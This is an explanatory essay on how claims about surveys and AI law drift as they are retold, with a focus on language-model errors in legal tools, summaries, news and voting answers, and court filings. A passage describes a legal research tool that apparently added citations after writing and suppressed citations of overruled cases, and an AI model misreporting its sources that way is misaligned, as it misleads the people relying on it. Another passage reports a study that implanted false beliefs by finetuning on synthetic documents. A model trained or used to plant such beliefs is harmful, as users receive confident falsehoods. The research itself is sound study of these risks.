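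A third survey shows how a mild answer can become a reason for policy. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers, in which 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century and 64% disagreed. A comment published by Improve the News, apparently about this survey, presents that agreement as a warning. It says that "one-third of researchers are warning" of a major catastrophe and concludes that it is time for a pause.

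### How claims about studies differ from claims about statutes

Unlike a statute, a study usually has no official current text. The 2022 survey's results appear on a web page, in a 2024 preprint and in a 2025 journal article, and the versions differ slightly. On the web page, AI Impacts says that 69% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, while the journal article gives 68%. It is sensible to prefer the peer-reviewed version, but no official body has declared the web version invalid.

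A new study also doesn't replace an earlier one the way a new law replaces an old one. When the EU changed the date for high-risk AI, the old date stopped being the law, but after the 2023 survey, the 2022 result was still a record of what 559 people answered that summer. A new survey can make "half of AI researchers believe" false without any announcement, but it can't make "In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least 10%" false. AI Impacts last updated its 2022 page in May 2023, so a reader who checks the claim there will find the 48% and no mention of the 2023 survey's 38%.

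A writer can repeat a legal deadline of 72 hours without losing anything, but a study's uncertainty is part of its result. The survey's median answer was 5%, and Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A report that gives only the median leaves out how much researchers disagree.

Finally, quoting the statute in force correctly is enough to establish the maximum fine, because the law itself sets it. Quoting a survey correctly establishes only what the respondents wrote. Whether AI researchers in general agree depends on who didn't reply, and how well their answers indicate the real risk depends on whether AI researchers can forecast such things at all. Grace and colleagues say the estimates "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". A headline that AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity leaves out both qualifications, much as researchers in the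 muscle-disease literature turned a hypothesis into an accepted fact by citing it.

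## Language models as a link in the chain

Someone who wants to know what the EU AI Act bans can ask a chatbot instead of reading a briefing. The chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. The chatbot's answer is usually a secondhand claim, and the model can change that claim at several points.

### Where a model can change a claim

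A model learns from the AI Act and from writing about it, including summaries of the emotion-recognition ban that leave out the exception for medical and safety uses. It doesn't store these texts as separate documents. *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research software (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), describes what a model keeps as "a highly compressed representation of its training data". An answer from memory may therefore follow the most common wording instead of the official one. A model trained before July 2026 will also have learned only the old timetable for high-risk AI.

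Many chatbots also search for documents and give them to the model along with the question, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The search can find the wrong page. For the emotion-recognition ban, it might return the European Commission's list of banned practices, which lists no exceptions. For the timetable, it might return the older of the Commission's two timeline pages. Magesh and colleagues warn that even when the model is given the right page, it may follow its training instead if it has learned from far more text about a general rule than about the special case on the page.

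The model then shortens what the search found and can drop a condition, as a journalist might. It also cites a source, which may not be where the claim came from. For example, it can take a claim from a law firm's page and cite the Act. Magesh and colleagues suspect that one product wrote its answers first, added citations afterwards and suppressed citations of overruled cases. Some statements that came from overruled cases, which most needed checking, had no citation.

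A model's mistakes can end up in sources that other people cite. OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, reports that Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* contained quotations that ChatGPT and Claude had made up or attributed to the wrong people. Rosenbaum has acknowledged the errors and is working on corrections. But anyone who quotes the uncorrected edition will be citing a real book, and later models may be trained on both the book and the text that quotes it.

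### Invented, misgrounded and outdated sources

A chatbot's citation can let the reader down in different ways, as these made-up answers about the AI Act show.

| Fault | Example | What a reader finds on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | "Regulation (EU) 2025/9999 bans emotion recognition at work" | No such regulation |
| Misgrounded answer | "Shops may not use emotion recognition", citing Article 5 | A real article that covers only workplaces and education |
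| Correct report of an outdated source | "The rules for AI in hiring apply from 2 August 2026", citing the original Article 113 | The same date, in a text that a later law has amended |

A reader can expose the invented source by searching for the regulation's number, but has to read Article 5 to catch the misgrounded answer. Neither check reveals the outdated date, because it appears in the original Article 113. The reader also has to find out whether the law has changed.

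People use the word "hallucination" for some or all of these faults. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it makes a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports it. They use "misgrounded" only for answers that are otherwise correct, but a false answer can also cite a real source that doesn't support it.

LexisNexis, which sells legal research software, has used "hallucination" more narrowly. It advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which is true only in that the links lead to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked its tool for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned a real case that another judge had decided.

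### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues asked three commercial tools 202 legal questions between March and May 2024. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that had changed or that differed between places, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick questions that the tools got wrong. They graded the answers by hand, and a grader who had not seen the original grades agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

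LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinating on about one in six. Westlaw's competing tool, AI-Assisted Research, was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated in a third of its answers. Ask Practical Law AI, a more limited product from Westlaw's owner, also hallucinated in about one answer in six, but only about 20% of its answers were accurate. The other 62% were incomplete, meaning that the tool refused to answer or cited no source for its main points.

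Magesh and colleagues report in their abstract that the tools hallucinate "between 17% and 33% of the time". That range makes Ask Practical Law AI look about as reliable as Lexis+ AI, but it avoided errors mostly by giving incomplete answers. When incomplete answers are excluded, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Westlaw's high rate is partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, because a single false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated.

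For comparison, the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-4, a general-purpose model, without letting it search. It hallucinated more often than the legal tools. But the researchers' instructions to GPT-4 included "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", which may have made it answer more firmly.

Many of the errors resemble kinds of drift that people cause. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land as in force, citing the case in which Missouri's Supreme Court had struck it down. Someone who skimmed the decision would have found the law described there and might have taken the answer as confirmed. In another answer, Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognising users' rights in what they created in an online game, but the court had only described an announcement by the company that ran the game.

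These rates don't show how often a lawyer would get a bad answer in ordinary work, because the researchers wrote many of the questions to probe likely weaknesses. The rates are also more than two years old, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

### Summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific papers from ten models, the newest of which they tested in March 2025. They checked whether each summary made a broader claim than the paper. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

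- described a whole category of people or things instead of the ones in the study
- put a past result in the present tense
- recommended an action

For example, one paper reported that a procedure for blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no other surgical options. When the chatbot DeepSeek summarized the paper, it called the procedure "a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients.

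Peters and Chin-Yee also varied the instructions. They either simply asked the model for a summary, told it to work step by step, or told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that had generalised conclusions. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% had such conclusions.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
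| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader in every model except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may produce more of them, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. They haven't tested this explanation. They tried only one wording of the request, so the result doesn't show that every request for accuracy has this effect.

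Some of the paper's own figures are easy to misread. It says LLaMA 3.3's tendency to generalise rose to "39 times" that of the abstracts, but its table shows 89% for the model against 20% for the abstracts, about four and a half times as many. The 39 is an *odds ratio*. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so they grow much faster than percentages when something happens most of the time.

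The same problem affects a comparison with human writers. Peters and Chin-Yee say in their abstract that summaries by language models were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations than summaries by people. This figure is also an odds ratio (4.85), and the ratio of the percentages must be smaller, so even a journalist who copied the sentence exactly could exaggerate the finding.

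The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise research for other experts. They were not significantly broader than the original articles. Other people who summarise research may do worse, as the exaggerated press releases from British universities suggest.

The broader conclusions were not necessarily wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported them, and changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" may do no harm. But the same kind of change could turn "48% of respondents in 2022" into "half of AI researchers believe", which makes answers from one summer sound like a lasting fact about the profession.

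### News assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger test with the BBC. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the answers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages. The EBU reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major problems with accuracy.

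A missing attribution could count as a significant problem, so the 45% does not mean that nearly half of the answers were false. The title of The AI Track's article, *AI Assistants Misrepresent News in Nearly Half of Responses, Study Finds*, blurs this distinction. The article reports that Gemini misstated changes to the law on disposable vapes. ChatGPT gave outdated information, naming Francis as the current pope months after he had died.

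Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. The EBU and BBC attributed most of the difference to sourcing, which was seriously flawed in 72% of Gemini's answers and under 25% of each of the others'. They were particularly concerned about answers that credited a news organisation with a false claim it had never made. A reader who trusts the organisation is more likely to believe such a claim than one with no source.

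ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reported an improvement since an earlier BBC test, in which 51% of answers had significant problems. It said that "only 37 percent did for the EBU study", but the EBU reported 45%. The 37% probably covers only the BBC's part of the new test, which would be the fair comparison with the earlier test.

### Voting rules

A test from October 2026 is a better guide to current products. McQue (2026) reported the results for the American public radio network NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Dewey Square Group ran the test for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, using questions from real voters. The test covered Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine.

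According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR report, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. The rates varied so much between chatbots that the overall figure of 13.9% describes most of them poorly.

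Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This is a reasonable objection, since most voters would use the website or the app. But McQue also reported that the nonprofit got similar results on the website, so the setup probably doesn't explain most of Claude's errors. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

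Voting rules resemble AI laws in that official texts set out both, the details vary by place and change over time, and old descriptions remain online. In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A company that relied on a similar mistake about the RAISE Act would register too late. However, none of the questions were about AI laws, so the error rates may not apply to them.

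A Washington Post test shows how errors can pass from one model to another through the web. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the newspaper had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots often made mistakes because they cited websites with wrong information, which AI also seemed to have helped write. A chatbot could cite such a page accurately, and a reader who checked the citation would find the claim there with no sign that a model had produced it.

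### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contained AI hallucinations. It had 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, though many involve lawyers.

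Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, has separate categories for invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented authorities. Its best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers in 2023 over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The database lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations for it. For *Coomer v. Lindell*, a 2025 case in Colorado, it lists four invented cases, two false quotations and five misrepresentations. Even in these cases, which are known for invented sources, checking that every source exists would have missed many of the faults.

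Asking a model to correct its own work is also unreliable. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found made-up quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

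The database can't show how often AI puts errors into filings, because nobody has counted the filings people wrote with AI. In a statement quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says the database does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. A case appears only if someone notices the problem, a court mentions it in a decision and Charlotin finds that decision. The database probably undercounts misrepresented authorities more than invented ones, because reading a case takes longer than discovering that it doesn't exist.

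Comparisons between countries are also unreliable. On 10 October 2026, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases were American, according to Vaquill, which sells legal software. American court records are easier to search, so this doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless.

New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools, which is plausible. But courts may decide a case months after the filing, and recent totals can grow as he finds more decisions. The 117 cases he had logged for the fourth quarter by 23 November are therefore weak evidence of a steep drop. A fall could also mean that the remaining errors are harder for courts to notice.

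Charlotin concludes that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". The database counts decisions about filings with hallucinations, but Robert describes its falling totals as a drop in "court filings that contain hallucinations". A reader could easily mistake the totals for a count of the errors.

### Models that rewrite each other's output

If a chatbot summarises a page that another chatbot wrote, the claims in the summary have passed through two models. Researchers have studied much longer chains by repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it or to another model.

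Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. The 450 texts came from news stories, book summaries and film scripts. Another model then scored how many of the facts in each new version still matched the original.

One news story was repeatedly translated into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the car was only damaged and was worth "up to £50,000". After ten, the story no longer mentioned the driver and a bus had been fined $50,000, so the car's value had become the penalty. After 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation. Someone who saw only the last version would have no reason to suspect that the original was about a fined driver.

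News stories translated through Thai lost facts roughly five times as fast as those translated through French, probably because the models had learned from less Thai text. In the most complicated chain, each round went through four languages and used two models, and only about 5% of the facts still matched after ten rounds (50 translations). Texts also lost facts when models repeatedly rephrased them in English.

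*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) studied how tone and style change as language models repeatedly rework a text. The researchers ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps, using six models to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Rephrasing changed texts least, while the freer tasks made different texts more similar in positivity, difficulty and length. Rude language disappeared quickly. The researchers did not measure factual accuracy, so a chain could score as stable even if the text lost an exception to a rule. The results after one step did not reliably predict the results after many. In one comparison, the model that produced the less toxic text at first produced the more toxic text after nine steps.

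Both experiments used older models, and those in the translation chains were small. Claims about a law are also unlikely to go through 100 rounds of translation. The experiments are better evidence of how errors accumulate than of how fast they would accumulate in current chatbots.

Mohamed and colleagues found two ways to reduce the loss. One was to lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At the lowest setting, the texts lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then barely changed. Peters and Chin-Yee found a similar benefit in single summaries, where the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change this setting, though.

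The other was to give the model stricter instructions not to add, omit or modify any details. This kept more of the facts, whereas asking for accuracy made most of the research summaries worse. The difference may come from the task, since a translation can keep every detail but a summary has to leave some out, and "do not introduce any inaccuracies" does not specify which ones to keep. Naming the details to keep, such as the dates, the exceptions and who took part in the study, might work better, but neither study tested that.

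## How language models weigh repeated and conflicting sources

A chatbot that answers from memory may have been trained on a few copies of a statute and hundreds of briefings about it. If it searches first, it may find pages that disagree. Researchers have studied how models handle both situations, though rarely with laws.

### What training rewards

During training, a model predicts the next piece of a text over and over, and the training program adjusts it to make the real continuation more probable. Suppose a share p of the passages about a rule continue one way and the rest another way. If the model gives the first continuation probability q, its average penalty is

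−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. If nothing else in the text helps, the model does best by matching the frequencies.

If 80 of 100 passages about the EU's emotion-recognition ban stop after "at work" and the other 20 go on to mention the exception for medical and safety uses, training pushes the model towards leaving out the exception 80% of the time. If 70 of the 80 writers copied one newsletter and everyone else wrote independently, a reader who knew this would count ten accounts without the exception against 20 with it, because copies of the same source add no evidence. The model's training penalty is the same whether or not the 70 copied, so training still pushes it towards 80%.

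Training text rarely shows who copied whom. According to *MAPLE* (2026), a study of labels in training data, developers lose even the web address, which often reveals the outlet and country, when they reduce pages to plain text. They commonly remove duplicate pages, but not pages that paraphrase the same briefing.

Real models do more than match frequencies. They also use the surrounding words, so a prompt that starts like Article 5 may bring out the official wording, while a casual question may bring out the common paraphrase. The number of different wrong answers also matters. In an example from *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), half of the texts give the right answer and the other half are split evenly among N wrong ones. A frequency-matching model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N, so the right answer is the most likely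 whenever N is at least 2. Independent errors about a deadline would similarly be spread over several dates, leaving each less likely than the right one. Copied errors all give the same wrong answer, as when two law firms and a news site repeated the Council's "three months" for the AI Act's marking duty.

Commentary can easily outnumber the statute, because a law has one official text in each language and any number of people can write about it. None of these studies counted how often an AI law's text and commentary on it appear. The imbalance is probably worst just after an amendment. For example, people had been writing about the August 2026 date for high-risk AI for two years before the EU changed it.

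### How often a fact appears

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more of these documents. Letting a model look up documents reduced this dependence. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared saved versions of one open model, OLMo, and found that the link between frequency and accuracy appeared early in training and then grew stronger.

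A larger test covered 38 models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked each model to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of published works and some with fewer than 50. Software then checked the references against databases. For 16 of the models, the results roughly followed the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ).

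P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which is only a stand-in for the amount of training text on it. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Together, P and S explained 60% of the variation in the score. In a simpler straight-line version, ten times as many works on a topic added about 0.08 to the score, so repetition helped, but with sharply diminishing returns.

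Smith and colleagues also cite work on "knowledge overshadowing", in which facts that appear often suppress related facts that appear rarely. A famous ban and its rarely mentioned exception seem to fit this pattern.

Most of these results come from older or smaller models, and newer ones fail differently. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models had to complete the passage each fact came from and, separately, answer questions about the fact. By the first test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without time to reason, they failed to reliably recall about 26 to 34% when asked in different ways.

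Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and could directly recall 85% of those it had stored. For the least-viewed pages, it had stored 94.5% and could directly recall 63% of those. Reasoning before answering raised recall by about 11 points for popular facts and 20 for rare ones.

A current model might therefore complete the text of Article 5 correctly, including the exception, and still omit the exception when someone asks whether employers may use emotion recognition. This is a guess, because Calderon and colleagues did not test laws. They also chose facts that do not change over time, so their results provide little evidence about how models handle a deadline that a legislature has moved.

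### Training on false documents

These studies show whether a model has learned a fact, but not what happens when repeated text contradicts it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by training models on documents that asserted false facts. They adapted *synthetic document finetuning*, a method from Wang and colleagues. For each false fact, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They then trained an existing model further on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

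After training on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, Llama 3.3 70B used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. For most of the 24 false claims tested, models trained this way also kept to the false version when researchers told them they had been trained on something false, or when another model argued against it. They held less firmly to blatant falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity.

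Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to see what made the training work:

- The false version usually began to take over somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.
- For plausible facts, training several times on a smaller set worked about as well as using new documents throughout.
- More varied documents made little difference to direct questions, but made the model much more likely to apply the false fact in related tasks.
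- Attributing the claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no difference.

Repetition alone can change the answer to a plain question, and the apparent authority of the source may not matter much. Claims about AI law are vulnerable to this because a missing exception or an old date is plausible, and the false facts that were easiest to implant were those already most plausible to the model. The same mistake can also appear in varied forms of commentary, including newsletters, slides and client briefings.

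However, the 2,000-document figure can't be applied directly to errors on the web. Slocum and colleagues usually trained a model on one fact at a time, after its main training, with documents that all supported that fact, whereas the web contains both correct and wrong accounts. Llama 3.3 is also an old model by now, though size alone may not solve the problem, because the method worked better on larger models. Longer reasoning can help a model recall a rare fact, as Calderon and colleagues found, but it barely helped the model that Slocum and colleagues tested to reject a false one.

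False facts placed in the prompt were much easier to dislodge than those learned in training. The model used them in related tasks but often dropped them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training models to accept facts supplied this way worked better than a prompt alone. Under repeated objections, however, these models still abandoned the facts more often than models trained directly on the false documents. Challenging a model may therefore correct an error from a search result more easily than one from training.

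### When pages in the prompt disagree

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), an early study of conflicting web pages, found that models relied too much on a page's relevance to the question. Many stylistic changes that sway human readers had no effect on the models or made a page less persuasive to them. If current models still behave this way, a blog post titled "Does the AI Act ban emotion recognition?" could sway a model more than Article 5 of the Act, which is written in legal language and does not repeat the question.

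Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied how the publisher of a claim affects language models' answers. They showed 13 models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or company, and asked which detail was right. They then added source labels and measured how the probability of each answer changed. If a model gave an answer a 50% probability without labels and 60% when a label attributed it to a government agency, the label's effect was ten percentage points. Overall, government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, with named individuals and social media users last.

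Repetition reversed this order. Schuster and colleagues put a government agency's table against a social media user's, and varied how they presented the weaker source:

| Support for the weaker source | Average shift |
|---|---|
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30 points |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6 points |

In the first two cases, all 13 models switched to the social media version. In the third, they kept the government's version. The models responded to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it, even though the number of people should matter much more.

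Telling the models that repetition should not influence them reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original order. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers with and without the repeated table. Combining this training with a prompt about credibility cut the effect by up to 79%.

All 13 models had at most 72 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first. Models that do reason may handle sources better. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave reasoning and non-reasoning models documents in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, forums and fan fiction. In one pair, an encyclopedia entry put an invented institute's budget at $11 billion and a short story put it at $9.5 billion. Reasoning models such as o3 did much better than GPT-4o, which does not reason first. All the models could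 say which sources were better when asked, but they did not always apply that knowledge.

The models did worst when the bad source was the only relevant one. Although told to ignore untrustworthy sources and admit when they did not know, every model repeated its claim more than 35% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current error rates may be lower. But the result suggests that a poor summary of a law is most dangerous when a search fails to find the statute.

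Favouring official sources would help with many questions about AI law, but not all. A model that favoured both government sources and repeated claims could choose the Council's mistaken "three months" over the figure in the Official Journal.

Dates influence models too. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes an experiment by Fang and colleagues, who added made-up publication dates to passages without changing anything else. Models that rank search results ranked the passages higher when they had newer dates. Favoring newer sources is often sensible, but a blog post from November 2026 can still repeat the AI Act's old timetable.

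Models can also give old pages too much weight. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led a model to change answers it had previously got right. Stating explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying helped with larger models. An outdated page about the AI Act would do less harm if it were labelled "correct until July 2026" at the top.

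### Teaching a model where text came from

Some researchers have tried to put the missing source labels back into training. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, taught a model to cite the training document that contained a fact. They did this in five steps:

1. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people, with each fact in only one document.
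2. They gave each document an identifier made from the first letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".
3. They trained the model on the documents with the identifiers inserted. In different runs, the identifier came at the start, at the end or after every sentence. They also added copies with the sentences in a different order.
4. Using questions about half of the documents, they trained the model to give an answer followed by the identifier.
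5. They tested it on the other half, which it had read but had never practised citing.

The model answered 89% of the test questions correctly when the identifier followed every sentence of the training text, and its first-choice identifier was right for 47% of those correct answers. Putting the identifier only at the start or end worked poorly, unless the model first recited the rest of the document. Repeating it after every sentence made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

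The model had only 1.1 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better. But the experiment avoided a problem that arises with real claims. A description of the AI Act may appear in thousands of documents, and a model trained this way could correctly cite the newsletter where it learned a claim without directing the reader to the law itself. For readers to trace the claim back to the statute, the labels would also have to record which documents relied on which.

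A model might also learn which labels mark reliable statements. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model on statements about which famous person an alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two random strings, or tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers in the same training data, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new tagged statements without questions. It learned more from those with the reliable tag, although nothing in the new data showed which tag was reliable.

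The difference was small but grew with model size, and the main experiment used a model with 2.8 billion parameters. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag, which is hard to explain.

Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that credible names made no difference. The two results are compatible because the random tags perfectly predicted whether a statement was right, while a famous name in a document is a much weaker clue. A model may need many examples of official texts being right and summaries being wrong before it treats them differently.

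Other researchers have put web addresses in front of training documents. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens (pieces of text) to match one trained on 100 billion without them. The model may have learned to favour useful sites. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) offers that explanation and a simpler one, that the labels just help a model organise its training text. In that study, topic labels worked about as well as addresses, which fits the simpler explanation, but in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* they had no noticeable effect.

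*MAPLE* reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping labels that showed where a news text came from, and suggests trying publication dates next. Dates could be especially useful for law, because a model could learn that the old timetable for high-risk AI comes from texts written before July 2026.

### Overruled cases and amended statutes

Researchers have tested whether models notice that law has changed. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), models had to state from memory the year a US Supreme Court decision was overruled. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), Zhang, Savelka and Ashley made the task easier by giving models the full text of the later decision, which stated what it overruled, but the typical opinion was more than 17,000 words long.

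Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named everything a later decision had overruled in 73% of 236 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 71%. When asked whether the later decision had overruled a named earlier one, GPT-5 correctly said yes 75% of the time. Gemini scored only 42%, mainly because it often answered "unknown". Both scored 100% when asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but comparing the years is enough to answer that.

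GPT-5 was right for 82% of the overruling decisions since 1954, but only 35% of those before 1882. The older group has just 17 cases, so the 35% figure is very uncertain.

The newest version of a statute is not always the right one, because the version that governs a dispute generally depends on when the events happened (*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, 2026). A case about whether a company trained its staff properly in 2025 would normally depend on the older wording of the AI Act's literacy duty. The test questions in *LexKairos* (2026) cover the knowledge this requires, such as which version of a statute was in force on a given date.

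Prior and colleagues tested models on 312 questions about German statutes. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. The objection is valid only because an amendment the month before had removed the need for a signed letter. In another, a police officer orders a blood test in March 2017 without asking a judge. The order was unlawful because the amendment that would have allowed it came later that year. The table shows how often models reached the right outcome on questions about a single provision.

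| Question | Model | From memory | Web search | Versions filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after training | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| Older law applies | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and ChatGPT-5.1's 40% is lower than guessing would score on those. It never declined to answer, and its legal reasoning was never fully correct. It seems more likely that it confidently applied the old rule than that it guessed. Newer models will have learned about these amendments, but any model that answers from memory will have the same problem with the next amendment.

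The from-memory scores may be somewhat unfair. The models had instructions to rely only on the legal texts provided, but in this setting they received none. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of the 113 older-law questions, as instructed, and these counted against it. Excluding those questions, its score would be 45%.

Web search did not reliably fix the problem. Models using it did clearly better on questions about events since late 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines favour current versions of a law. There was no significant gap when models answered from memory, so Prior and colleagues call the evidence that the models themselves are biased towards recent law "mixed".

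In the method that worked best, a program chose the version of the statute instead of the model. The program found the date in the question and removed every version not in force on that date before the model saw any legal text. Accuracy fell substantially when Prior and colleagues turned this filter off.

A filter like this needs a merged text for each date, and models cannot yet produce one reliably. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a test in which models applied amending instructions to a statute. They got the text exactly right half of the time for a single amendment and 21% of the time for a chain of amendments. Some of the misses may have been harmless, since the test required exact wording.

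For the AI Act, the filter would also need the date when each provision became applicable. For an event in October 2024, a filter based only on the dates each version was in force would correctly return the original Act, including its ban on emotion recognition at work. A model could then generate the false claim that an employer had broken the ban, which did not apply until four months later.

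## How a model should check and word a secondhand claim

In December 2026 an employer asks a chatbot whether the EU's high-risk rules already apply to a tool that ranks job applicants. They don't, because the July amendment moved the start date for hiring tools to 2 December 2027. But a model that searches the web will find pages that give the old date as current. Two of these were published on 28 August, a month after the delay became law. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) told companies to carry out regular bias checks and keep technical records "Starting 2 August 2026", and Duman (2026), in *The EU AI Act's HR Deadline Has Passed*, called 2 August the "binding deadline" for AI in recruitment.

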